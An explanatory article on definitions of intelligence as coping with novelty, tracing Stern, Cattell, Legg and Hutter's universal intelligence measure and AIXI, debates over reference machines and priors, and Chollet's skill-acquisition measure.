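# Intelligence as the ability to handle novelty: definitions of general intelligence and their use in AI safety arguments

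## What does it mean to call intelligence the ability to handle novelty?

Some psychologists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers define intelligence as the ability of a person, animal or machine to cope with situations it has not been specifically prepared for. By this definition, intelligence depends less on what a system can already do than on how well it copes when its existing routines don't work. The German psychologist William Stern had published the idea by 1912, and it now influences how some researchers test AI systems and what they expect of them.

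A chess program may beat every human player but be unable to play any other game, while a child may learn to play an unfamiliar board game passably in ten minutes. The program is far better at chess than the child will ever be at any game, yet many people would hesitate to call it more intelligent. Definitions of intelligence as the ability to handle novelty are meant to explain why.

### Skill and ability

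In this literature, a task is a problem together with a way of scoring success at it, and skill is how well a system performs a given task. The environment is whatever the system acts on and receives observations and rewards from, such as a board and an opponent for the chess program or a kitchen for a household robot. Priors are what a system knows or assumes about a task before it has any experience of it. The child brings many priors to the new game, such as that players take turns and that the rules bind both sides, while the chess program has whatever its programmers wrote into it. Generalisation means performing well on cases that differ from those the system learned from.

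Skill is fairly easy to write down as a formula. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, takes a system π and a set of tasks M, and lets R(π, μ) stand for the system's result on one task μ. Its average performance is then

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], summed over every task μ in M,

where p(μ) is the probability of meeting each task and E marks an expected value, because results can vary by chance. Somebody has to choose M and p, and the choice settles a great deal. If M contains only chess, the program scores near the top and the child near the bottom. If M contains fifty assorted board games, the order may well reverse.

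Hernández-Orallo distinguishes tests of what systems do from tests of what they are able to learn to do, which he calls "ability-oriented". On his account, measuring intelligence takes more than measuring skill on a large enough set of tasks. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, gives the clearest explanation of why a longer list of tasks is not enough. If developers know all fifty games in a test in advance, they can write rules for each one or train the system on each one. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, they can reach whatever level of skill they like, and the score is then a poor guide to how the system would do on a fifty-first game. Chollet's measure therefore relates the skill a system gains to the built-in knowledge ("priors") and experience it used to gain it.

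### The idea in psychology

Stern published his definition in a 1912 book on testing schoolchildren. *Almost Forgotten Research Contexts* (Heinemann, 2023) gives it in translation as "general intellectual adaptability to new tasks and conditions of life". The same book by Stern introduced the intelligence quotient, a child's mental age divided by actual age. A ten-year-old who performs like a typical twelve-year-old scores 1.2, or 120 on the familiar scale. Stern thought the tests might indicate a child's underlying disposition, whereas school examinations showed what the child knew. He also distinguished intelligence from talent. According to a 1915 review of the English edition, *The Psychological Methods of Testing Intelligence*, he considered talent a "material" efficiency, tied to some particular content, and intelligence a "formal" one.

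Stern's phrase, however, conflates novelty with breadth. A system can handle novelty well and still be narrow. *Intelligence?*, a 1922 article in *The Psychological Clinic*, defines specialised intelligence as the ability to solve new problems in one field. A mechanic who can diagnose engines of unfamiliar design but is helpless with an unfamiliar tax form has this kind of intelligence.

In a 1921 symposium, *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, the American psychologist S. S. Colvin called Stern's definition "somewhat too narrow" because it puts too much weight on problems and gives too little credit to animals that learn only by trial and error. Colvin preferred to equate intelligence with the capacity to learn. He also noted that test items such as vocabulary lists and arithmetic drills require little ingenuity. They record what a person has learned, and the tester infers from this how well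 the person learns. The inference holds only if everyone tested has had a common opportunity to learn the material. That may be roughly true for pupils in one school, but it is not true for a schoolchild and a machine trained on a large library, which makes Colvin's condition useful to AI research.

One remedy is to test learning directly. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes "dynamic" tests, in which an examiner sets a series of problems, gives feedback after each attempt and watches how the person adapts. These tests cost more than ordinary ones and are more open to examiner bias, so they have never become standard for people. When machines are tested, the examiner's role can be automated, which removes much of the difficulty.

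The computer scientists Legg and Hutter also gathered dozens of older definitions, many of which explicitly mention novelty. W. V. Bingham defined intelligence as an organism's ability to solve new problems, and James Drever thought the least bad definition was the capacity to meet novel situations, or to learn to do so. Legg and Hutter observe that the emphasis on learning and adaptation makes sense only if the individual may face situations it could not have anticipated. They developed their own formula from that reading. It averages a system's expected reward over all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones.

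The most lasting version of the contrast between skill and ability is the psychologist Raymond Cattell's distinction between crystallised and fluid intelligence. Legg and Hutter summarise Cattell's fluid intelligence as a general and flexible capacity to deal with problems and complexity. Crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and ability that a person has accumulated over time. An adolescent may match an adult in fluid intelligence but have less crystallised intelligence, simply because they have had fewer years to acquire it. A vocabulary test draws mostly on crystallised intelligence. Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out how a sequence of simple shapes continues, rely on fluid intelligence. Cattell meant the distinction to refine the older theory that a single general factor, g, underlies all mental performance. Among machines, the chess program is an extreme case, with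 a great deal of crystallised skill and almost no fluid intelligence.

Robert Sternberg's "triarchic" theory of 1985 divides intelligence into analytical, creative and practical parts, and dealing with relatively novel tasks belongs mainly to the creative part. Legg and Hutter report that psychologists, including Sternberg, now consider the model outdated. Sternberg later defined intelligence as skill in achieving whatever one wants within one's own social and cultural setting, a definition that does not explicitly mention novelty.

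The most quoted sentence in this tradition, that intelligence is what you use when you don't know what to do, is best credited to the neurobiologist William Calvin's reading of the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. Writers often credit it to Piaget himself, but it looks like a paraphrase. Calvin's wording changed over the years. *The Emergence of Intelligence* (Calvin, 1994) has "the sophisticated groping that we use when not knowing what to do", and the popular version appears in *How Brains Think* (Calvin, 1996). *Pumping Up Intelligence* (Calvin, 2001) attributes the remark to two of Piaget's books, without quotation marks or a page number. Piaget's own account, at the opening of *The Psychology of Intelligence*, is that a person acts when something upsets the balance between organism and environment, and the action tends to restore it. Its emphasis is different, because it is a theory of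 adaptation in general and covers hunger as well as puzzles. Calvin's 2001 version usefully adds that intelligence is for situations in which "neither innateness nor learning has prepared you". A test of novelty has to rule out both of these sources of preparation, priors and experience.

### How the idea entered AI

For much of its history, AI research followed a different definition, based on tasks. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, described AI in 1968 as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. This definition lets a machine succeed by any means, and Hernández-Orallo considers it an anomaly that AI consequently produced many systems that did the tasks without being intelligent.

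Hernández-Orallo also offered a competing definition. Paraphrasing John McCarthy, another founder of AI, he described the field as the effort to get machines to carry out tasks that they "have never seen and have not been prepared for". Chollet quotes this phrase and contrasts it with Minsky's definition. A program that files taxes perfectly would meet only Minsky's definition, while a robot that manages clumsily in an unfamiliar kitchen would meet only McCarthy's.

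*Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources* (Thórisson, 2020) defines a system's generality as its ability to handle variety, complexity and novelty autonomously, without "calling home" to its makers for help. Kristinn Thórisson argues that novelty is unavoidable, starting with the example of a walk through a city. The relevant variables that a walker meets in one hour interact in so many ways that nobody could compute the right responses beforehand and store them in a table. Any agent in the physical world therefore has to produce some of its knowledge on the spot, with limited time and energy. The argument is sound for cities but weaker for chess endgames or tax forms, where stored answers can cover many cases. This may be part of why AI succeeded first in such closed domains.

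### New to whom?

"Never seen" is ambiguous, and this ambiguity causes much confusion about AI systems. Chollet distinguishes two cases. A situation is new to the system if it was absent from the system's training or experience. Such a situation is also new to the developers if they did not foresee it.

The second condition matters because developers can do the thinking and pass on the result. In the 1960s, Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric analogies like those in intelligence tests. The program had not practiced, so each problem was in a sense new to it. But Evans knew what such problems looked like, and he had worked out a general method for solving them and coded it into the program. In Chollet's view, the developers solve the test in cases like this, so he wants test tasks that neither the system nor its developers have encountered before.

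Something can also be new to everyone, meaning that no person or machine has yet known or solved it. Chollet's pair leaves out this third sense.

Suppose a laboratory finishes training a model in January, and outside testers give it some problems in June. One is a puzzle in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule, and the model has to apply the rule to a new grid. The testers kept this puzzle secret, so it is new to the model. But the format has been public for years, and the developers could have generated thousands of similar puzzles to train it on, so a correct answer may be due in large part to their foresight.

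Next the testers present a video game designed in March, with its own rules and no instructions. Neither the model nor its developers could have prepared for this particular game, so it is new to both, though not to its designer, who knows how to win.

The last example is an unproved mathematical conjecture. A proof would be new to everyone and absent from the training data, but the conjecture itself may be very familiar to the model. The model may have trained on every paper about it, including ones on the standard techniques and failed attempts, and the laboratory may have chosen it as a target.

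The three problems do not all test the same ability, so they should not be ranked as easy, medium and hard versions of one test. A model could prove the conjecture with the help of a long record of related work, yet do badly in the game, where that record hardly helps. It could also master the game in minutes and never discover anything. Proving the conjecture is evidence that a model can make discoveries, while mastering the game is evidence that it can adapt to the unforeseen.

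Novelty also comes in degrees, as Thórisson stresses; today's situations resemble yesterday's without matching them in every detail. One more cat photograph is barely new to a program trained on thousands of them, while making coffee in a stranger's kitchen involves much more novelty. A noughts-and-crosses program that has worked through every possible position is at the bottom of the scale. It plays perfectly, but by Chollet's account it does not generalise, since nothing that could happen in the game is uncertain to it. There is no agreed unit for how far a situation is from what a system already knows, so anyone who calls a test "novel" needs to say how it differs from the training and from what the developers expected.

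### The case of the expert

An obvious objection is that much intelligent behaviour involves little novelty. A senior physician who recognises a common illness at a glance, or a chess grandmaster who plays a well-known opening, is doing familiar work that most people would call intelligent. If people use intelligence only in situations they haven't prepared for, experts would seem to need less of it as they improve.

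Chollet replies that such skill is a product of intelligence, and that observers mistake it for intelligence itself. People are not born knowing chess, so anyone who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn. In people, then, skill at chess is good evidence of that ability. A program may reach the same level without such an ability, so its skill is not good evidence of one. Hernández-Orallo makes this point with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. The intelligence went into making the program, so one could fairly say that the research team defeated Kasparov with the help of a powerful machine.

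This explains the grandmaster well, but it is less successful with the difference between a child and an adult, which Legg and Hutter raise. Children adapt quickly, but they also make mistakes, including errors of reasoning, that an adult would know to avoid. If accumulated knowledge is only a product of intelligence, the adult's better judgement does not count as intelligence, which many people will find hard to accept. Legg and Hutter treat the matter as a question of time scale. Solving a hard problem at once depends largely on experience, while solving it eventually may take only blind search through a vast number of options. They conclude that intelligence lies in learning as quickly as the problem allows. This answer is reasonable, but it partly settles by definition what they set out to find. People ordinarily use the word "intelligence" for both quick learning and experienced judgement,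 as Cattell recognised with his two terms, and a definition based on novelty covers only quick learning.

A physician's work is also less routine than the objection implies. Patients differ, and part of expertise is noticing when a case that looks familiar is a different illness. Because novelty is a matter of degree, expert work usually involves some of it. The objection does show that skill has value of its own. Chollet accepts this, and agrees that task performance is the right thing to measure when people only want a system to handle a task as specified.

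### What counts as progress

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) follows the philosopher Rudolf Carnap in treating a definition of intelligence as more or less satisfactory for a purpose, rather than simply right or wrong. Chen's purpose is to compare people with AI systems, and he wants "more intelligent" to mean the same thing for both. This is hard to achieve. The same chess rating, for example, supports different conclusions about a person and a program because they acquired their skill in different ways.

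The choice of definition also affects what researchers study. Thórisson compares a working definition to a searchlight, and warns that scientists whose definition leaves out a key aspect of their subject may end up studying something else without noticing. In his example, psychologists who defined a child's cognitive development as the difference in ability between two dates would collect and compare scores but learn little about how a mind grows.

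In AI, the dispute has surfaced as the "AI effect". The historian Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics answered that it was not thinking. On a task-based definition, the critics were changing the standard after it had been met. Chollet thinks they had a point, because if intelligence lies in acquiring skills, no single skill could have demonstrated it. On his view, each success showed what the programmers could do but left open whether the program was intelligent. But if critics can always say after the fact that a task was not novel enough, no result can prove them wrong. Critics can avoid this problem by specifying in advance what would count as new, and to whom.

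Suppose a company's latest model passes forty professional exams that the previous one failed. By Minsky's definition, each pass is an advance. By a definition based on novelty, we can't tell how large the advance is without knowing how much of the exam material was in the training data and whether the developers prepared the model for these exams. The difference may not matter to an employer who wants the work the exams cover. It does matter to someone trying to predict what the model will do in circumstances nobody planned for, because passes on familiar material are weak evidence about that.

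## How do Legg and Hutter measure intelligence?

Legg and Hutter's score, which they call universal intelligence, averages a system's performance over every environment that a computer could simulate, giving simpler ones more weight. Any such average requires someone to choose the tasks and their weights. Legg and Hutter tried to make one choice for all systems, so that a fly, a chess computer and a person could in principle be compared on one scale.

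### From ten definitions to one

Legg and Hutter began with ten definitions by psychologists, including Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, and David Wechsler, whose tests later became the standard. The definitions describe an individual dealing with something outside itself, such as a problem or a situation. They also imply that the individual has a goal, since it can succeed or fail, but they don't specify the goal. Legg and Hutter added that the individual should succeed in many different situations, because many of the definitions stress learning and adaptation. They combined these features into an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that chooses actions.

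Legg and Hutter quote a statement by 52 experts that lists mental faculties such as reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and quick learning. Legg and Hutter's own definition names none of these, and they treat such faculties as means of getting results. An agent that lacked one would probably score lower because it would do worse in some environments. A machine that got the same results in a quite different way would be just as intelligent.

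### Building the formula

The formal version uses reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent, written π, is any rule that takes the whole history so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. The environment, μ, is a similar rule for the next observation and reward.

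Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a coin game. In each round, the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, sees the result, and keeps the coins if the guess was right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice this from the results and change its guess.

Legg and Hutter use rewards because an examiner can't assume that the agent understands instructions. People train dogs in much the same way. The agent always has the same narrow goal of collecting reward, but it can earn reward for anything from winning a game to solving a puzzle.

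V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on when the rewards are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first is ahead by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second is ahead by 936 to 900. Researchers usually handle this by discounting later rewards at a fixed rate. But a fixed rate also limits how far ahead it is worth planning, and whatever the limit, some task requires planning further. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. Each environment then determines how its rewards are spread over time, and V always lies between 0 and 1.

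The "wide range" consists of all computable environments that meet this condition. They may involve chance, as long as a computer could calculate the probabilities. No known law of physics falls outside this class, so the restriction seems mild. There are infinitely many such environments, however, so if each had the same positive weight, the weights would add up to infinity.

Legg and Hutter therefore weight each environment by its Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ). This is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment on a chosen reference machine, which is a universal computer able to run any program. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A typical random string of that length has high complexity, since no program much shorter than the string itself will do. Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight, so the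 weight is 2^(−K(μ)). The full formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the class.

The Greek capital upsilon, Υ, stands for universal intelligence. The weights add up to at most 1, so the score also lies between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but no examiner would accept that answer. If preferring simple hypotheses is intelligent, an agent that does so should benefit on average, and it will if simple environments are given more weight.

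Intelligence won't benefit an agent every time. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a stranger lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. Answering "yes" wins the note, so after a few rounds a sensible player says yes every time. The player doesn't know that the stranger will shoot anyone who says yes in round thirteen. A less intelligent player who hasn't spotted the pattern may say no and survive, but only by luck. A program with a special rule for round thirteen is longer than the same program without it, so the formula gives less weight to the environment with the trap.

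Complexity is also different from difficulty. An environment that takes a long program to describe gets a low weight, even if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

### How some simple agents compare

Legg and Hutter check the formula against agents whose ranking seems obvious. An agent that acts at random scores low. A basic learner, which records what each action has earned after each observation and usually picks the action that has earned the most, scores higher because almost every environment has some regularity it can use. If its records also cover the previous step, the learner can succeed in an environment that rewards alternating between "up" and "down". If it plans two steps ahead, it will climb a playground slide to get the larger reward for sliding down, while a short-sighted agent stays at the bottom and collects a smaller reward.

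By Legg and Hutter's reasoning, the chess computer Deep Blue scores below the basic learner. Chess has little weight because it takes a fairly long program to describe, and Deep Blue scores poorly in other environments. They are less sure how people would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for processing signals from human senses, and they suggest that some learning algorithms might not score much lower than a person. This is a strange result for a measure that began with definitions of human intelligence, but it follows from counting all computable environments, most of which are unlike the world people live in.

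The formula doesn't mention novelty, but every environment in the sum is new to the agent at the start, in the sense that the agent isn't told which environment it is in. It begins with an empty history and has to learn from its observations and rewards which actions lead to reward. The same first action may lead to lasting reward in one environment and none in another, so no fixed routine does well in all of them.

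### Solomonoff's prior and AIXI

The weighting goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed a general method of prediction. If the reference machine reads random bits as its program, a particular program of length ℓ turns up with probability 2^(−ℓ). Solomonoff's prior probability for a string x is the sum of these values over all programs whose output begins with x, so strings with short programs are more likely than patternless ones. To predict the next bit, the method drops every program that conflicts with the data so far and averages the predictions of the rest, giving shorter programs more weight. If the data follow a fixed computable rule, the number of wrong predictions is at most a constant multiple of the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence.

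AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, extends this method from prediction to action. It is a mathematical ideal that nobody could build exactly. AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, starts with a universal prior that favours simple ones, and updates the probabilities after each observation. It then considers all possible futures and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. It explores when the information gained would raise its expected reward later, so it needs no separate curiosity. No agent has a higher Υ than AIXI when Υ is calculated with the same reference machine as AIXI's prior. But a specialist may beat it in a single environment, just as a dedicated chess program would beat an agent that still had to learn the rules.

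AIXI is easy to misuse as a standard for judging current models. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm. It is therefore fairer to compare it with a model's architecture and training procedure together. A fair comparison with an already trained language model would require first giving AIXI the same training data.

An agent's universal intelligence score doesn't indicate where its ability came from. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a lookup table can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The table lists what AIXI would do in every situation that could arise during the first k steps, where k is large enough that later rewards hardly matter. None of these situations would be new to whoever wrote the table. Legg and Hutter would still count a gigantic table of precomputed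 answers as highly intelligent if it really worked in a huge range of environments, because they care only about what a machine can do. Chollet objects that their measure ignores priors and experience.

### When the reference machine changes

Suppose there are only three environments, A, B and C, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights are about 0.125, 0.031 and 0.001. A specialist that earns the full reward of 1 in A and nothing elsewhere scores 0.125. A generalist that earns 0.6 in all three scores lower than the specialist, at 0.6 × (0.125 + 0.031 + 0.001), or about 0.094.

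On another reference machine, the shortest program for A might take 6 bits, while those for B and C stay the same length. The ranking of the two agents would then reverse, even though their behavior hasn't changed.

| | A | B | C | Specialist's score | Generalist's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First machine | 3 bits | 5 bits | 10 bits | 0.125 | 0.094 |
| Second machine | 6 bits | 5 bits | 10 bits | 0.016 | 0.029 |

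On the first machine, A carries about 80% of the total weight, so a system that can handle only A scores very well. A specialist in C would score only 0.001. The formula gives no bonus for breadth itself. Deep Blue's score is low partly because its speciality is complicated.

The choice of machine matters much less for Kolmogorov complexity than for Υ. Any universal machine can run another's programs through a translator, so switching machines changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. In Solomonoff prediction, this adds at most a fixed number of errors. But the weights of Υ change exponentially with the number of bits. Three bits change a weight by a factor of eight, and a hundred bits by a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter knew that a different machine could reorder agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

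Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, shows how bad the effect can get. For any environment, such as chess, one can build a machine that runs it when given the one-bit program "1" and requires a long string of zeros in front of every other program. The favoured environment then has a weight of one half. If the string has 21 zeros, all the other environments together have a weight of less than one millionth, so an agent's "universal" intelligence is almost exactly half its score in the favoured environment.

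Leike and Hutter show that this kind of bias can affect AIXI itself, using what they call a dogmatic prior. They take any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, and construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment most of the weight. While AIXI follows the policy, it sees just what it would see in a normal environment, so it never gets evidence against the penalty for departing. AIXI therefore expects very little reward from departing, and keeps to the policy unless the future reward it expects from the policy falls close to zero.

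Several results follow from such constructions:

- With a dogmatic prior, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on an ordinary machine.
- For the ordinary AIXI there is a machine on which it scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1.
- Any computable policy, even doing nothing, comes as close as one likes to the top score on some machine.

Even on a simple prediction task, AIXI will do worse than someone tossing a coin if its dogmatic prior holds it to a policy that gets only every third bit right. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which keeps AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on time and program length, from acting at all.

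Solomonoff prediction avoids this problem because a predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, whereas an agent sees only the consequences of what it did. If an agent's prior makes an action look disastrous, the agent never tries it and never finds out that the prior was wrong.

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory test of naturalness that would exclude them. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another and found that the ranking he was looking for doesn't exist. Requiring a short translator to some trusted machine would still leave someone to choose that machine. Legg and Hutter wanted to settle the choice of tasks and weights once and for all, but it still depends on the choice of machine. The proofs leave open whether the choice between sensible machines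 would much affect how real agents compare. The toy example suggests that it might whenever two agents are close, since a difference of three bits was enough there.

### Tests that a computer can run

No program can calculate Υ, because doing so requires identifying the shortest program for each environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest would require knowing what every shorter program does, and no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. Legg and Hutter compare this problem to randomness in mathematics. A sequence is random if it has no regularity, but nobody can check for every possible regularity, so statisticians run many separate tests. Legg and Hutter see no reason to weaken a definition just because the tests for it are imperfect.

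Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built a practical test by sampling. They generate random programs, run each one as an environment, and average the agent's rewards:

Υ̂(π) = (1/N) · Σ V̂(π, pᵢ), summed over N sampled programs pᵢ,

where V̂ is the total reward in a single trial. The formula needs no explicit weights, because random bits produce short programs more often than long ones. Legg and Veness call the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ.

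Their reference machine is BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction for random output. They discard any environment that needs more than 1,000 computing steps in a cycle, which excludes programs that never stop. They also run every program twice, the second time with gains and losses swapped, so that an agent acting at random should average zero.

Legg and Veness acknowledge that the choice of language affects which agents the test favours. A language built around lists would favour agents that handle lists well. Simple languages like BF favour small abstract puzzles, rather like those in IQ tests. A machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics would bring the test closer to the real world but would be much harder to build. They reply to Hibbard that, with a fairly natural machine and ordinary learning algorithms, the choice should affect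 the results without making the test useless. This is a reasonable hope, but anyone who reports an AIQ should also say which machine was used.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, think sampling of this kind wastes most of the examiner's time. By their estimate, the sixteen or so simplest environments carry about 95% of the weight, and "more interesting things" may happen in the rest. Many simple environments always return the same observation and reward, so they can't separate good agents from bad ones. In complex environments, the interesting part may be hard to reach. If it takes one particular sequence of twenty two-way choices, an agent choosing at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of seeing it.

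They propose that every environment be "reward-sensitive", meaning that the agent can always still affect its total reward within a set number of steps. They replace Kolmogorov complexity with a computable quantity that adds the logarithm of the environment's longest response time to the length of its program. They also drop Legg and Hutter's cap on total reward, because under a cap most of the reward tends to come early and hasty agents do too well. Their "anytime" test adapts its difficulty to the agent, and the examiner can stop at any time and still have a rough score. They leave the number of environments and the length of each trial to the examiner, but expect these choices, and the choice of machine, to matter less as both numbers grow.

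Hernández-Orallo's earlier test, the C-test, used letter series graded by a similar kind of complexity. People's scores on it correlated strongly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. In 2003, however, Dowe and P. Sanghi showed that quite simple specialised programs could do reasonably well on typical IQ tests. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe took this as a sign that the C-test, too, captured at most part of intelligence.

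### Should simple environments count for more?

Hibbard questions Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor. Solomonoff's method treats programs as candidate explanations of the data, so it makes sense to prefer short ones. Legg and Hutter's formula uses programs to define the environments that test an agent. Longer programs define harder tests, so one could argue that they should count for more. Because the formula gives them less weight, a few lucky moves early in a trivial environment may add more to an agent's score than good play in a very difficult one.

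A test can give complex environments more weight only up to a point. If there are infinitely many environments and the total weight is finite, the weights must eventually shrink towards zero, and a finite number of environments will decide nearly the whole score. Hibbard accepts this and proposes using a finite set of environments from the start, written in an ordinary programming language with a minimum and a maximum program length. The examiner could then give complex environments as much weight as simple ones, or more. Weighting all environments equally is no solution, because under some conditions a no-free-lunch theorem implies that all agents get the same score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also object on practical grounds that it isn't clear where to set the minimum, and that without easy environments the test is of little use for weak agents.

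The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reject the appeal to Occam's razor altogether. They welcome judging decisions across a wide range of environments, as statistical decision theory does, but they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. Machine learning researchers have other arguments for simple hypotheses, for instance that they are easier to compute with or generalise better from limited data, but these arguments don't depend on the truth being simple. Dominitz and Manski also find the word "simplicity" vague. Where several hypotheses fit the evidence, they see no need to pick one, since a scientist can report what follows from each.

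The last point hardly affects AIXI, which keeps every hypothesis that fits the data and averages over them. The charge of vagueness holds up better than it first seems to, because Kolmogorov complexity is exact only for a given machine, and changing the machine changes what counts as simple. The main objection is sound. With infinitely many environments, the weights must decline somehow for the sum to be finite, but this mathematical requirement is not evidence about the world. Without a separate reason to think that an agent will mostly meet environments with short programs, Υ is a poor predictor of how well it will do.

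### Computing time is free

In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment waits for the agent to act, so an agent that answers in a millisecond and one that takes a thousand years get the same score if they choose the same actions. Legg and Hutter deliberately left out any penalty for computation. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They consider computational efficiency a worthwhile engineering goal but not part of the definition of intelligence. The formula does favour agents that learn from little data, because agents that need more data lose reward while they learn.

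The rat example is persuasive about how people ordinarily use the word "intelligence". But others, including the AI researcher Pei Wang, define intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, and Hibbard finds Wang's case convincing. Hibbard adds that the universe seems to be finite and, by one physicist's estimate, can hold no more than about 10⁹⁰ bits. Time is also limited, since Thórisson's walker in the city has to act before the traffic lights change. If the world changes while an agent deliberates, an agent that considers every possible future before each step will do badly, however good its eventual choice would have been. Υ therefore describes what any physical system could do with unlimited time to think.

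### Repairs and extensions

The dogmatic prior harms AIXI because AIXI doesn't explore enough, so the natural fix is to make it explore more. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent by Tor Lattimore whose average performance over time approaches the best possible, whatever the reference machine. To achieve this, it has to try actions that it already expects to be very harmful or dangerous. It may also meet the guarantee by walking into a trap, because once it can't escape, even a poor result is the best available. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points to Thompson sampling as another way to add exploration, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true.

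AIXI considers only computable environments, but it isn't computable itself, so no environment it considers can contain AIXI or another agent like it. This is another gap in AIXI as a theory of intelligence, because people and machines constantly deal with others who are reasoning about them. Genewein and colleagues report that a recent extension addresses this by letting the agent reason about environments that include other universal agents.

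Other work changes the design of the agent or its goal. The established universal agents were all model-based, which means they predict what the environment will do and then plan. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, which directly predicts how much reward each course of action will bring. It is the first model-free universal agent proven to get within any chosen margin of optimal performance in the long run. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with a general utility function, which assigns a value to whole histories of actions and observations, so the environment doesn't need to send rewards. The function must be continuous, which roughly means that the distant future can change the value only slightly. Otherwise, there may be no best policy.

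Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, use the measure more loosely, as a continuum of intelligence with human-level AI partway along, superintelligence further on and AIXI at the end. They don't calculate a score for any existing model. They concede that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong guide to usefulness in our world, and suggest giving more weight to tasks of present or future human interest. For the reference machine, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a general predictor on it. The data would then serve as the prior, but somebody would still have to decide which sources are interesting.

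## How does Chollet measure intelligence?

Chollet's measure roughly divides the skill a system gains by the knowledge and experience that went into gaining it. It counts only tasks that require something beyond what worked in training. Legg and Hutter's measure instead counts what an agent achieves, whether the agent learned to do so or started with the answers.

### Buying skill

*On the Measure of Intelligence* begins by objecting that developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or training data. This is less obvious with training data, because a system that learns from data seems to acquire the skill on its own.

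Chollet answers with the example of a very simple learner, a table that stores each situation it has seen together with a good response. In a new situation, the learner finds the most similar stored one and gives the same response. It generalises slightly, since the match needn't be exact, but more data never improves the way it judges similarity. If the task is a video game, developers can generate as much play as they like and fill the table until almost every situation has a close match. The learner then plays that game extremely well but can't do anything else.

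Chollet gives the real example of OpenAI Five, a program that played the team video game Dota 2. OpenAI trained it on 45,000 years' worth of play, and it beat top human players. However, it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet suggests that a better test of intelligence would measure how quickly such a program learns to play characters it has never used. A strong human player can often do well with a new character on the first attempt.

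### The ladder of generalisation

Chollet ranks systems by how far they can generalise beyond what they have already encountered. The lowest-ranked systems don't generalise at all, because they face no uncertainty. They include the noughts-and-crosses program and a sorting program with a proof of correctness. The sorting program can sort lists that nobody has tried before, but the proof already covers those lists.

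Local generalisation means handling new examples of a familiar problem after seeing many others. An image classifier trained on thousands of labelled photographs of cats and dogs does this when it labels a new one. Broad generalisation covers a category of related tasks, including situations that the system's makers could not have foreseen. A robot that could walk into any kitchen and make coffee would have it. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks, in many domains, that share only abstract features with anything the system has met. In 2019, Chollet placed only humans and possibly some other animals at this level, and doubted that any AI system had reached even broad generalisation.

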